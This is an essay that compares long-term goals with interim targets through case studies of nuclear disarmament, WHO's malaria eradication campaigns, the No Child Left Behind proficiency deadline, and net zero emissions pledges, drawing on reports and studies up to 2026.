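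Something similar happened in November, when Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen for the first leaders' talks on nuclear arms since New START lapsed. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Xi called for the destruction of all nuclear weapons. But China still refuses limits on its own arsenal of over 600 warheads until the United States and Russia, which have more than 5,000 each, make deep cuts. A government can gain credit from the distant goal while avoiding the nearer commitment, but China objects because of the relative size of the three arsenals, and would do so even if Xi had never mentioned abolition. Xi also proposed a crisis communication mechanism among the three powers, an interim step much like the hotline of 1963. The leaders announced no concrete agreement on arms control.

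## Malaria: eradication as the goal, and control as the alternative

Governments talked about total disarmament for years without organising much of their arms policy around it, but the World Health Organization (WHO) took its distant goal for malaria more seriously. In 1955 it set out to end the disease worldwide, and it persuaded dozens of governments to rebuild their malaria programmes for that purpose. It gave up the timetable in 1969 and backed the goal again in 2007. The record therefore covers years before the goal, under it and without it.

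Malaria is a parasitic disease that mosquitoes carry from person to person. *Control* means reducing cases and deaths to a level that a country can accept, then working indefinitely to keep them there. *Elimination* means ending local transmission in one country or region, though that place must still prevent the disease from returning. *Eradication* means ending human malaria everywhere, after which every country can stop working against it. These definitions come from WHO's *Malaria eradication* (2020), a report by an advisory group of scientists and public health experts. In the 1950s, officials also used "eradication" for what is now called elimination.

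### How the programme worked

Early in the twentieth century, health workers fought malaria by draining marshes, hanging nets and treating the sick. Specialists argued over whether to use short, intensive campaigns or permanent local services. By 1939 most favoured permanent services, and the American malariologist Mark Boyd wrote that malaria control "should not be a campaign, it should be a policy".

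The insecticide DDT revived the case for campaigns. Many malaria mosquitoes rest on indoor walls, where a coat of insecticide kills them. Earlier sprays had to be repeated every week, but DDT lasted for six months to a year, so teams could cover large rural areas. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) describes how a mathematical model by George Macdonald added to the enthusiasm. Macdonald showed that shortening the lives of adult mosquitoes cuts malaria transmission far more than reducing their numbers does.

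Shortening mosquitoes' lives can reduce malaria transmission more than reducing their numbers, because the parasite needs roughly ten days inside a mosquito before a bite can pass it on. If 90 per cent of mosquitoes survive each day, about 35 per cent live through those ten days (0.9¹⁰). If spraying lowers daily survival to 70 per cent, fewer than 3 per cent do. Halving the number of mosquitoes, by contrast, only halves the infectious bites.

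In 1951 researchers in Greece found mosquitoes that DDT no longer killed. Supporters of eradication took this as a reason to eradicate malaria quickly, before DDT stopped working elsewhere. They also argued that a campaign with an end would cost less than controlling the disease indefinitely. Critics doubted that eradication could succeed in places with poor roads and no health service. They also warned that people protected for a few years would lose their partial immunity and be in more danger if the spraying stopped. WHO's member governments approved the Global Malaria Eradication Programme by a large majority in 1955.

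An expert committee designed the campaign in phases. After a preparatory phase, teams sprayed every house in the malarious areas during the attack phase. In the consolidation phase, the teams stopped spraying and health workers searched for the remaining cases, mainly by going house to house. A UNICEF official expected the attack phase to take four or five years and consolidation another three.

The committee also suggested that spraying stop once an area had fewer than 0.5 infections a year per 1,000 people (later 0.1), provided that staff were testing the blood of more than a tenth of the population each year. The committee wanted local experience to guide the decision, but campaign managers quickly adopted the figures as pass marks.

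Tropical Africa had the most malaria, and in 1955 nobody knew how to stop transmission there. WHO left most of the region out of its global eradication programme. Keusch, Kilama and colleagues (2010), in *The Global Health System*, remark that the programme was never global. In 1962 WHO added a "pre-eradication programme", mainly for Africa, to build the health services that a campaign would need.

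### What it achieved

Keusch and colleagues credit the programme with considerable success in 25 countries. Most were fairly rich or were islands, and a few were poorer but had good health services and seasonal malaria. WHO's register of places certified free of malaria grew from 13 entries at the end of 1969 to 22 at the end of 1973, among them Spain, Taiwan, Jamaica and Cuba.

Some of these places would have eliminated malaria anyway. Fifteen of the 22 had a long history of control, and the other seven were islands with tourist economies that could afford continual mosquito control. The United States, which WHO certified in 1970, had set up its own agency in 1946 to rid the southern states of malaria. None of the countries on the register had been highly malarious, except in pockets. WHO's advisory group thinks the same successes might have come without a global campaign. But Nájera and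 colleagues point out that the demand for total coverage spurred on countries with the staff and organisation to meet it.

### What the goal displaced

The evidence of crowding out is stronger here than in disarmament, because the people running the eradication programme deliberately stopped other work. They abandoned marsh drainage and protection against bites, which they considered unnecessary and even contrary to the goal of eradication. At first they also considered antimalarial drugs unnecessary. In 1955 UNICEF's regional director told its board that control was "a primitive technique". International funds went only to governments that accepted both the goal and WHO's methods, so a health ministry that preferred drains and clinics had to pay for them itself.

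Not every ministry changed what it did. Critics accused several governments of relabelling their control programmes as eradication programmes to get eradication money. Where the accusation was true, that money funded ordinary control.

Research suffered because the planners assumed that they already knew enough. According to the malaria researcher Ian McGregor, support for research shrank quickly throughout the world, and nobody saw much need to train specialists in a disease that was expected to disappear soon. "It took 10 years and a war to halt this tragic trend," McGregor wrote. The war was in Vietnam, where the US army needed new drugs against resistant malaria. In 1948 the specialist Lewis Hackett had joked that the next campaign might eradicate malariologists. Young staff trained to follow the plan later replaced experienced malariologists who wanted to adapt it to local conditions,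 and other malariologists became managers of spraying operations.

Many governments also ran the campaign through separate organisations with few links to their general health services. This worked for spraying, but it worked badly for consolidation, which depended on someone noticing the last few cases in remote villages. In Sri Lanka, which WHO had treated as a model, malaria worsened from 1963 to 1967 and the surveillance system did not respond. A large epidemic followed in 1968 and 1969.

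DDT could have caused some of this even without an eradication goal. A cheap spray that worked almost everywhere would have made drainage look old-fashioned and research less urgent. But DDT doesn't explain why donors refused to fund other methods, or why managers paid little attention when researchers confirmed in 1960 that the parasite was becoming resistant to chloroquine, the main drug. The managers still expected spraying to end transmission, which would have made the drug unimportant.

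The planners, however, thought eradication was near. The 1955 decision turned a long-term vision into a short-term goal, and a country following UNICEF's schedule would finish in about eight years. A drug that might be ready in ten years, or a scientist who would take that long to train, seemed of little use. Interim work suffered because people believed the end was near, unlike in back-loading, which happens when they believe it is far away.

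WHO's intensified smallpox campaign (1966–1977) also aimed at eradication but avoided most of these mistakes. Its planners had studied the malaria failure. They gave countries principles and examples instead of directives, worked partly through existing health services, and continued research throughout. The campaign began with mass vaccination. Then William Foege and colleagues in Nigeria tried finding each outbreak quickly and vaccinating the people around it, and WHO adopted this approach elsewhere. Researchers also supplied a simpler needle and a vaccine that tolerated heat. Smallpox was an easier target because a highly effective vaccine existed from the start, but the campaign shows that an eradication goal need not displace research.

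### The money after 1969

In 1969 the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member governments vote, accepted that some countries could not end malaria soon. It called control a "necessary and valid step" for them and kept eradication as the ultimate aim, without a time limit. If the eradication goal had simply been diverting money from control, funding for control should have risen after this decision.

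UNICEF and other large agencies moved their support from malaria to general health programmes. Keusch and colleagues put foreign aid for malaria control at less than $20 million a year between 1975 and 1994, or about $364 million in total. In the mid-1970s, severe epidemics broke out in several countries, particularly in the Indian subcontinent and Turkey.

Donors were much less willing to pay to control malaria than they had been to pay to end it. This is the best evidence from malaria for the mobilising claim.

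The dates do not fit perfectly, though. The United States, which had supplied more than 85 per cent of WHO's special fund for eradication, stopped contributing in 1963, six years before the Assembly changed course, so the goal had not been enough to keep the main donor. In the 1970s an economic crisis squeezed aid budgets, and oil shortages raised the price of insecticide. Governments also had trouble with the new strategy, which was more flexible than the old one but which WHO had explained poorly.

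The goal of eradication may also have contributed to the later fall in funding. Donors had paid for a campaign that was meant to end, and *Setting targets for HIV/AIDS* (Bhatia, Enoch and colleagues, 2019) notes that high spending became hard to defend once cases had fallen. By 1969 many programmes had also lost the specialists who could have designed an alternative. A community that had never promised eradication might have raised less money in the 1950s but kept more of it in the 1970s. The fall in funding is therefore partly evidence that the goal mobilised donors and partly evidence against the way the programme had used it.

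Malaria funding later recovered without an eradication campaign, which suggests that donors would pay for control under the right conditions. Worldwide spending on malaria research rose from an estimated $84 million in 1993 to $323 million in 2004. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, founded in 2002, had put $1.6 billion into malaria control by 2007. In these years governments had a nearer target than eradication, the UN goal of halting and reversing the spread of malaria by 2015. Keusch and colleagues give AIDS activists much of the credit for the recovery, because they had changed what rich countries thought they owed to the health of poor ones.

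### The goal's return

In October 2007, the Gates Foundation announced a renewed ambition to eradicate malaria, with WHO's endorsement. Annual deaths fell by half between 2000 and 2015, by the estimates WHO was using in 2019. But total funding levelled off from about 2010, so the revived goal did not keep it growing, at least not in the years after the financial crisis.

In 2015 the World Health Assembly adopted a strategy whose vision was "a world free of malaria", but it set no year for achieving this. Under its dated targets, countries were to cut the rates of malaria cases and deaths from 2015 levels by 40 per cent by 2020, 75 per cent by 2025 and 90 per cent by 2030. At least 35 countries were to eliminate the disease by 2030.

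WHO then asked its advisory group whether eradication was feasible. In August 2019 the group endorsed the goal but refused to set a date, mainly because of projections for Africa, which had about 200 million malaria cases in 2017.

| What countries do | Cases in 2030 (millions) | Cases in 2050 (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep coverage at 2017 levels | 198 | 203 |
| Raise treated nets and effective drugs to 80% coverage | 33 | 27 |
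| Add indoor spraying at 80% coverage | 13 | 11 |
| Also add a vaccine that blocks transmission | 7 | 5 |
| Or add a longer-lasting drug instead of the vaccine | 6 | 4 |

In the first row, the risk to each person falls by more than a third by 2050 because of better housing, growing cities and other changes, but population growth cancels the gain. The group stressed the figure in the third row. Even with very good use of existing tools, 11 million people a year would still catch malaria, mostly in scattered pockets of west and south-east Africa. The modellers did not include new ways of killing mosquitoes that bite outdoors, which might make a large difference there.

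The group argued that nobody could write a credible plan or estimate its cost without a known way to end the last cases. Its members had also concluded from 1955 that leaders who promise eradication early to raise money will tire their donors when the date passes. They feared that a second failure could set the cause back by decades. They proposed making rolling five-year and ten-year plans and setting a final deadline later. One member thought a deadline was not premature.

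The group thought malaria control was justified even if eradication was never achieved. Its economists estimated that raising coverage of control measures to 90 per cent by 2030 in 29 countries, which have 95 per cent of the world's malaria, would cost an extra $34 billion, prevent 4 million deaths and add $283 billion to national incomes.

### The case for a deadline

Two weeks later the Lancet Commission on Malaria Eradication, a group of 41 experts, called for eradication by 2050. Ren (2019) notes in *Malaria Eradication Feasible by 2050, Says New Lancet Report* that both groups had studied the same social, environmental and economic trends. They also shared a member, Richard Feachem, who co-chaired the commission.

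The Lancet Commission on Malaria Eradication accepted that malaria would persist on current trends, but took the projection to describe what would happen without new action. *Engineering the Future* proposes replacing this modelled future with an "engineered" one, in which programmes are better managed and adopt new tools as they arrive. Spending would rise by $2 billion a year from about $4.3 billion, with governments of affected countries paying three quarters of the increase. The commissioners were also more hopeful than WHO's group about the drugs, vaccines and mosquito controls in development.

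They also argued against settling for control. Mosquitoes evolve resistance to insecticides and parasites to drugs, so a country that only controls malaria has to keep replacing both and may still see the disease increase. They thought a target date for eradication would help because it would bring "purpose, urgency, and dedication", a phrase reported in *Malaria can and should be eradicated within a generation*, from the Royal Society of Tropical Medicine and Hygiene.

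The two groups disagree mainly about what a deadline would do. The commissioners expect it to help produce the missing tools, while WHO's advisers want the tools first because they expect a deadline without them to lead to another failure. Governments have the same argument over climate deadlines, some of which depend on technology that companies have not yet developed at scale.

The polio and Guinea worm campaigns survived missed deadlines, which is some evidence against the fear that a second failure to eradicate malaria would be ruinous. In 1988 the Global Polio Eradication Initiative promised to end wild polio by 2000. It missed that date and later ones, but reported cases fell from 350,000 in 1988 to 33 in 2018. Governments resolved in 1991 to end Guinea worm disease by 1995, and in 2004 to end it by 2009. They missed both dates, but cases fell from about 400,000 in 1991 to 53 in 2019.

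The polio and Guinea worm programmes had advantages that the malaria programme lacked. Each could show that very few cases were left, and each had a loyal sponsor, Rotary International for polio and former president Jimmy Carter's foundation for Guinea worm. Even so, WHO's advisers found that money and commitment had become hard to sustain because polio eradication was taking much longer than planned.

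Polio also raises the question of whether a goal for one disease crowds out work on others. Many experts objected at the start that other diseases killed more people, and that some would be easier to eradicate. But the polio campaign's surveillance officers have detected outbreaks of yellow fever, cholera and Ebola in countries where routine surveillance was weaker.

The group that wanted a dated goal and the group that wanted an undated one had similar first priorities. Both asked for better use of nets and drugs, more research and more money from affected countries. Supporters of eradication had seen that kind of control as a rival approach in 1955, but by 2019 they saw it as the first stage of eradication.

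### Whether the milestones are being met

Countries are far behind the targets in the 2015 strategy. According to WHO's *World Malaria Report 2025*, there were 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024. The case rate rose from 59 per 1,000 people at risk in 2015 to 64 in 2024, against a target of 18. The strategy's target for 2025, a 75 per cent cut, works out at about 15, and its 2030 target at about 6. The death rate fell slightly between 2015 and 2024, from 14.9 to 13.8 per 100,000, against a target of 4.5.

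Setting interim targets with deadlines has not been enough to get the work done. The strategy called for $9.3 billion a year by 2025, but donors and governments spent $3.9 billion in 2024. Insecticide resistance, drug resistance, conflict and weak health services also held programmes back.

Elimination has gone better. The number of countries with malaria fell from 108 in 2000 to 80 in 2024, according to WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026), and Georgia, Suriname and Timor-Leste were certified malaria-free in 2025. Much of the recent success relied on sustained domestic funding, and there is little sign that it came at the expense of high-burden countries in Africa. The contrast between elimination and control could be a sign of crowding out if donors were funding elimination in countries with little malaria while neglecting those with the most, which Bhatia and colleagues warned against.

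Control has also gained a new tool in malaria vaccines, which 24 countries had introduced by the end of October 2025. In the pilot programme in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi, deaths from all causes except injury fell by 13 per cent among children in the eligible age group. Vaccines of this kind would not end transmission, however. When WHO's advisers added one to their model, the model still projected 9 million cases a year in Africa in 2050.

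Faced with funding cuts, national malaria programmes are putting proven protection for the most vulnerable people first, and work aimed at elimination is no longer a funding priority. The United States abruptly ended support for essential malaria work in 2025. The Global Fund's allocations to countries for 2026 to 2028 are 18 per cent lower on average, according to allAfrica's *Climate Change and Funding Cuts Threaten Malaria Targets*. This order of priorities reverses that of 1955, when donors would pay only for the distant goal.

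Results since then vary by country. In Burkina Faso, cases fell by 32 per cent in 2025 and deaths fell from about 3,500 to just under 2,000, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). Kenya confirmed 3.64 million cases in the year to September 2026, down from 5.54 million in 2023, but KBC's *Progress against malaria* quotes the health minister as saying the country has only 15 per cent of the money its strategy needs. In Mozambique, cases rose by 17.8 per cent in 2025, to more than 9.4 million, according to RTP's *Mortalidade infantil recuou em Moçambique enquanto malária afetou 9,4 milhões em 2025*.

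In the Americas, where cases fell by less than 5 per cent between 2015 and 2025, health officials have set a more modest interim target. CBC Barbados' *PAHO unveils new plan to accelerate malaria elimination in the Americas* describes a plan to halve the case rate between 2024 and 2030. The officials still aim for elimination but want to start by taking tests and treatment to the places where transmission persists. Just 22 municipalities had 43 per cent of the region's cases in 2025.

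## US schools: every pupil proficient by 2014

The No Child Left Behind Act, which President George W. Bush signed in January 2002, gave American public schools until the end of the 2013–14 school year to make every pupil proficient in reading and mathematics. Schools that fell short could have their staff replaced or be closed, penalties that a health ministry does not face for missing a malaria target. The act also made each state set out in advance how much progress it would require along the way, and these plans show how the states divided the work between early and late years.

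### How the law worked

Each state chose its own tests, decided what score counted as proficient, and set a yearly target for the percentage of a school's pupils who had to reach that score. A school had to meet the target in both subjects, for its pupils as a whole and for every group large enough to count, such as children from poor families, disabled children or children learning English. If one group missed one target, the school failed to make "adequate yearly progress".

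An escape clause called *safe harbor* let a group that missed its target still pass if the share of its pupils below the proficient level had fallen by a tenth in a year. A group that had been 30 per cent proficient could pass by reaching 37 per cent, even if the target was 65.

The penalties applied to schools that received federal money for teaching poor children. *Fifty Ways to Leave a Child Behind* (Davidson, Reback and colleagues, 2013) describes how they grew with repeated failure. Pupils could first transfer to a school that had not failed. If the school kept failing, its poorer pupils could spend some of its funds on private tutoring. After several years it could lose its principal or close.

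Congress adopted the goal of universal proficiency in 1994, but without a date. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Adequate Yearly Progress (AYP)*, most states did not make that goal a concrete part of their plans, and their yearly standards almost never rose in steps towards a final year. After 2002 every state's standards did. This is some evidence for the mobilising claim, although the deadline and the tougher penalties arrived together and either could have caused the change.

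### Twenty-three slow starts

In May 2008 the Center on Education Policy, a research group in Washington, compared the states' schedules. Hoff (2008), in *Steep Climb to NCLB Goal for 23 States*, reports that 23 states had asked for small gains at first and would need gains of ten points or more a year towards the end. Another 25 states and the District of Columbia had spread the gains more evenly. Florida and Kansas fell in between.

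California was one of the 23. The table compares its reading and language arts targets for elementary and middle schools with a straight line that has the same start and end. The state's figures from 2010–11 onwards assume that its steps stay the same size, which brings the final target to exactly 100.

| School year | California's target (% proficient) | Straight line (% proficient) |
|---|---|---|
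| 2002–03 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| 2003–04 | 13.6 | 21.5 |
| 2004–05 | 24.4 | 29.3 |
| 2005–06 | 24.4 | 37.2 |
| 2006–07 | 24.4 | 45.0 |
| 2007–08 | 35.2 | 52.9 |
| 2008–09 | 46.0 | 60.7 |
| 2009–10 | 56.8 | 68.6 |
| 2010–11 | 67.6 | 76.4 |
| 2011–12 | 78.4 | 84.3 |
| 2012–13 | 89.2 | 92.1 |
| 2013–14 | 100 | 100 |

By 2006–07 California had required only an eighth of the total rise in proficiency, and its target was more than 20 percentage points below where equal yearly increases would have put it. Schools had seven years to gain the remaining 75.6 points.

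Congress had tried to prevent this by requiring targets to rise in "equal increments", with the first rise within two years and the others at least once every three. But the law did not specify how much progress a state must require by, say, the halfway point. California planned eight steps of 10.8 points each. It waited two years before the first and three before the second, the longest the law allowed, and then planned one every year.

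State officials gave practical reasons for starting slowly. *States Starting Slowly on NCLB Proficiency Goals to Face Crunch, Report Says* (Samuels, 2008) quotes Mitchell Chester, who helped design Ohio's schedule. Ohio thought its schools would need time to adjust their teaching and improve the curriculum, so it expected modest progress early in the 12 years and steeper progress later. Others told Hoff that states had little experience of turning round bad schools and did not want to identify hundreds of them before knowing what to do.

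These reasons justify some delay. One researcher Hoff interviewed thought school improvement takes two or three years to show results. But California kept its target at 24.4 per cent through the fifth year, even though it had run its own school accountability system since 1999. Its officials replied that the federal system was different enough that people needed time to learn it.

Kevin Carey, an analyst at the think tank Education Sector, suspected a political motive. Congress was due to revise the law in 2007, and many of the schedules began to rise steeply in 2007–08. "They thought Congress would come along and refinance it for them," Carey told Hoff. Carey called this a guess, and the timing doesn't confirm it, because a state that waited as long as the law allowed would have reached its second step in 2007–08 whatever it expected from Congress.

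The distance of the deadline cannot fully explain the slow starts either, because the 25 states that raised their targets evenly faced the same deadline. South Carolina, for example, raised its high school reading target by 19 points every three years, from 33.3 per cent in 2002–03 to 52.3, 71.3 and then 90.3. The distant deadline allowed states to leave their largest increases until later, and about half of them did.

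A low target also does not prove that teachers did less, because schools could exceed it. In Carey's view, the clearest harm was that California delayed identifying and helping its worst schools.

### The impossible goal and the flexible rules

Hardly anyone thought that all pupils would be proficient by 2014. A federal evaluation found that as few as 12 states were improving fast enough. It is less clear whether this unreachable target did the harm, or whether Congress went wrong by letting the states define so many of the terms.

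In *The Accountability Illusion*, Cronin, Dahlin and colleagues (2009) used test results from 36 real schools to work out how each school would have fared under the rules of each of 28 states. Of the 18 elementary schools, one would have passed in Massachusetts and 17 in Wisconsin.

Actual failure rates varied just as widely. In 2002–03, 1 per cent of schools failed in Iowa and 82 per cent in Florida. Davidson and colleagues trace much of the variation to obscure statistical choices. Many states allowed a margin of error around each target, with wider margins for smaller groups. Alaska's target for English was 64 per cent, but a group of 20 pupils could pass with 39 per cent. Louisiana applied a very wide margin to safe harbor as well. At one New Orleans elementary school, the share of fourth graders proficient in English fell from 20 to 16.1 per cent, but the school still passed because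 the margin had lowered the required share to 7 per cent. Texas went further and, against a federal ruling, approved appeals from 1,718 schools, which saved 22 per cent of its schools from failing.

All these states had the same end point, so it cannot explain the differences between them. States also differed widely before there was a deadline. Under the 1994 law, Michigan had identified 1,513 schools as needing improvement, while Arkansas and Wyoming had identified none.

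The end point may still have pushed every state in the same direction. Joanne Weiss, who was chief of staff to Barack Obama's education secretary, says in *It's 2014. All Children Are Supposed To Be Proficient. What Happened?* (NPR, republished by KPBS, 2014) that requiring 100 per cent proficiency while letting states control the tests encouraged them to keep lowering the pass mark. Chester made a milder complaint in 2008, fearing that the target discouraged states from making their tests harder. An earlier study from the same research programme as Cronin and colleagues' concluded that the requirement was encouraging a "walk to the middle" in how demanding the tests were. That is a smaller change than a general collapse in standards, and Massachusetts kept its pass marks high. Davidson and colleagues also found that differences in exam difficulty did not explain the early differences in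 failure rates.

Ohio's proficiency targets can't be interpreted without knowing which tests they refer to. For fourth-grade mathematics, Cronin and colleagues give a baseline of 36 per cent proficient in 2002 and a target of 73.7 per cent for 2008. That appears to put Ohio ahead of an even pace to 2014, which would have reached 68 per cent by 2008, although Ohio was one of the back-loading states. But a guide for charter schools from the Thomas B. Fordham Institute, an education think tank, explains that Ohio replaced its old proficiency tests between those years, so the two percentages don't measure the same thing. The new pass marks were also fairly easy to reach, with none above the 40th percentile of a national sample.

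As the deadline approached, the discretion left to states could no longer hide the damage the target was doing. The Illinois State Board of Education's *2012 AYP Analysis* (2012) counts 420 high schools that met their yearly targets in 2005–06 and 11 in 2011–12. When almost every high school is labeled as failing, the label no longer helps officials choose which ones need attention. Morgan Polikoff, an education researcher at the University of Southern California, told NPR that states "stopped paying attention" because the target was unattainable.

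A single national test would have stopped states from lowering their pass marks, but it would not have prevented mass failure in the last years. A reachable goal would have given states less reason to bend the rules. The law's two weaknesses, an unreachable goal and state discretion over pass marks, probably made each other worse, and discretion caused more of the trouble in the early years.

### What schools did, and whether children learned more

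Polikoff writes that schools responded to the pressure by giving extra practice tests and concentrating on pupils just below the pass mark, which left less attention for stronger and weaker pupils. Schools also classified more children as disabled to keep them out of the tests, and some cheated.

Reback, Rockoff and Schwartz studied how the law's pressure affected job security, resources and productivity in schools. In their survey of the research, Davidson and colleagues cite that work among the evidence that gains may be modest on tests that carry no penalties. They also cite it for the possible harms of this pressure, which may change where teachers work, whether they stay in the profession and how much time they spend on untested subjects. Still, most of the studies they review found that pupils did better on the official tests after their school received a bad rating, at least in the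 short run.

Principals who cut history to make room for reading practice were worried about that spring's tests, which were a more immediate cause than the 2014 goal. The lost lessons resemble the marsh drainage that the malaria campaign stopped, but here an interim target displaced the useful work. This is especially likely when the target covers only two subjects and has a single pass mark.

Dee and Jacob (2011), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, tested whether the law affected learning. They compared states that already had their own systems for holding schools to account, where the law changed relatively little, with states that had to build such a system. If the law worked, scores in the states that had to build a system should have risen further above their earlier trend than scores in the other states. The scores came from the National Assessment of Educational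 Progress, a national test on which no state could lower the pass mark.

Mathematics improved, but reading did not. A companion paper, *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools* (2010), reports that the gains were concentrated among younger pupils, particularly those from disadvantaged backgrounds.

These gains had appeared at least four years before the deadline, so the distant goal had not led schools to postpone everything. But the comparison cannot show that the goal itself helped, because both groups of states received the 100 per cent requirement at the same time and differed in whether regular testing with consequences was new. Any effect that the 2014 goal had on all states equally, good or bad, would cancel out. The results are therefore evidence that near-term accountability can produce early action under a distant goal. Accountability was evidently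 not enough in every subject, since reading had the same deadline, tests and penalties as mathematics but did not show the same gains.

### Waivers and replacement

Congress did not revise the law in 2007, and the steep part of the schedules began. The Education Department eventually offered states waivers if they devised new ways to judge their schools. By 2014 almost every state had a waiver. About half of the states now considered how fast scores were rising as well as how many pupils passed. Ohio proposed in its request to halve the gap to full proficiency within six years. On the whole, states that had put off the hard years benefited from the delay.

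National test results in 2013 did not suggest that the original goal was close. In most racial and ethnic groups, fewer than half the pupils met the test's standard for proficiency. The only exceptions were Asian pupils and, in mathematics, white fourth graders.

Andrew Ho of Harvard told NPR that leaving no child behind was the right aspiration, but that it was a mistake to turn it into a target with punishments. But Sandy Kress, one of the law's architects, thought that giving up the clear goal meant giving up urgency. Kress also recalled that its drafters chose 100 per cent because any lower figure would have required them to say which children they did not expect to succeed.

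In 2015 Congress replaced the law with the Every Student Succeeds Act, which lets states choose their own long-term goals, though these can still be distant and demanding. Bellwether's *An Independent Review of ESSA State Plans* (2017) reports that Ohio aimed to raise the share of its English learners making sufficient progress in the language from 45 to 75 per cent within ten years. Fewer than 5 per cent of districts already met the standard. According to the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *Ohio Amendments to Approved ESSA Plan* (2026), the state proposed changes in April 2026 to how its plan holds schools to account, and coordinated them with a request for another waiver.

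## Net zero emissions by mid-century

Countries that delay their hardest emissions cuts leave more carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, where it stays for centuries, so they cannot fully make up for the delay later. American states that left the hardest years of their school targets until last could still, in principle, catch up with the others.

*Net zero* is the point at which people remove as much greenhouse gas from the atmosphere as they add. A country can reach it while still emitting some gases, such as those from aircraft or cattle, if it offsets them with *carbon dioxide removal*. The simplest method is to plant forests. Direct air capture uses chemical filters to take carbon dioxide out of ordinary air. Bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) burns plants in a power station and stores the resulting carbon dioxide underground.

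By November 2026, 137 of 198 countries and territories, which produce at least 76 per cent of global emissions, had a net zero target, according to *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (Net Zero Tracker, 2026). The usual target date is 2050, but *Which Net Zero?* (Armstrong and McLaren, 2022) lists exceptions including Finland (2035), Germany and Sweden (2045) and China (2060).

### One end point, several totals

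Suppose the world emits 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, close to the real figure, and reaches zero in 2050. If emissions fall in a straight line, they average 20 billion tonnes a year and total 500 billion over the 25 years. If they stay flat until 2040 and then fall in a straight line, they total 800 billion, with 600 billion in the first 15 years and 200 billion in the last ten.

| Path from 40 billion tonnes in 2025 to zero in 2050 | Total emitted (billion tonnes) | Largest yearly cut (billion tonnes) |
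|---|---|---|
| Halve by 2030, then a straight line | 350 | 4 |
| Straight line throughout | 500 | 1.6 |
| Flat until 2040, then a straight line | 800 | 4 |

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates that every 200 billion tonnes emitted raises peak warming by around 0.1 °C (reported in Mail & Guardian, *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target*, 2026). Waiting until 2040 to cut emissions would therefore add roughly 0.15 °C compared with a straight-line decline, even if the world still reached net zero on time.

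The world could try to remove the extra 300 billion tonnes from the air. *The role of framing in public support for direct air capture* (Sloot and Bostrom, 2024) cites estimates that direct air capture could remove up to 5 billion tonnes a year. At that rate, removing the extra emissions caused by the delay would take 60 years.

Sustainability by Numbers' *Net-zero* points out that clean technology gets cheaper because people buy it, so a rich country that waits until 2040 is leaving others to pay for the expensive early models. This weakens the usual argument for waiting, which is that prices keep falling. The post also mentions that a last-minute rush would be politically difficult. People resist abrupt change, and a government facing ten years of very steep cuts may well postpone the final date instead.

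### The charge of delay

Geden complained that the UN's temperature limits had become a substitute for action. Armstrong and McLaren fear that net zero could become one too. They think some leaders will commit in bad faith, with no clear intention of acting, and others naively, assuming that a cheap solution will turn up closer to 2050.

The 2021 Glasgow climate summit gave an idea of how much credit governments can get for distant promises. According to Climate Analytics' *No time for complacency*, their 2030 targets implied 2.4 °C of warming by 2100, or 1.8 °C with their mid-century net zero pledges included. Both calculations assume the same emissions up to 2030, so the 0.6 °C difference came entirely from what governments said they would do after that.

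McLaren and Markusson argue in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* that this has been going on for thirty years. They divide the history of climate targets into five phases, each with a new kind of target and a set of technologies that was supposed to make it affordable.

| Phase | Form of the target | Technologies promised | What came of them |
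|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere | Nuclear power, energy efficiency, forests | Britain completed one more nuclear plant |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Percentage cuts by a set date | Efficiency, cleaner fuels, carbon capture at power stations | Some efficiency and fuel switching, but little carbon capture outside research sites |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | A maximum concentration, such as 450 parts per million | Carbon capture, with BECCS to follow | Almost no deployment |
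| Durban and Doha, 2011–12 | A total budget of emissions | Removal, mainly by BECCS | Negligible outside computer models |
| Paris, 2015 | A temperature limit | More kinds of removal, including direct air capture | Still unproven in 2020 |

Their explanation centres on the computer models economists use to find the cheapest way of meeting a target. These models discount future costs. At 5 per cent a year, for example, $100 spent on carbon removal in 2070 counts as about $11 in 2025. Models that include removal therefore schedule a lot of it for late in the century and fewer emissions cuts now. Governments can take this result as evidence that gradual policies are enough. When emissions then fail to fall, modellers have to add even more removal, and the target can no longer be met in the models without a technology that was first included to save money.

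Researchers call this *mitigation deterrence*, meaning that people do less mitigation (cutting emissions) now because they expect to remove carbon dioxide later. It can happen without anyone planning it. McLaren and Markusson think that scientists can make each promise in good faith and recognise the delay only in hindsight.

Their most concrete example is the "capture-ready" power station. Companies kept building fossil-fuel plants on the understanding that they could fit carbon capture later, but they mostly never did. The expectation of carbon capture made it easier to build harmful plants in the present.

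The rest of the history is less conclusive. Its national examples come mainly from Britain, and a government that disliked expensive emissions cuts in 1997 might have avoided them even if nobody had mentioned carbon capture. McLaren and Markusson also say little about the technologies that did well. Solar and wind power have grown faster since the Paris Agreement than even the most optimistic forecasts, according to the UNEP summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). A 2010 plan that relied on solar panels becoming cheap would therefore have worked, even though it would have looked naive at the time.

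Still, a sixth phase may have begun. UNEP now considers warming past 1.5 °C unavoidable and wants governments to bring it back down by 2100. This would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the century, and UNEP isn't sure that is possible. UNEP published a separate study of this "overshoot" in September, and Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) objected that the study hardly mentioned phasing out fossil fuels.

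### What people do when they hear about carbon removal

If mitigation deterrence works through public opinion, people who learn about carbon removal should become less willing to support emissions cuts. Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017) tested this on 984 American adults. Reading about certain kinds of removal made climate change seem less threatening, which in turn lowered support for policies to cut emissions. The researchers inferred this indirect effect from two linked statistical relationships, which is weaker evidence than a direct fall in support.

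A later study by members of the same group, however, found no loss of support for climate policy, according to the Ford School's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy*.

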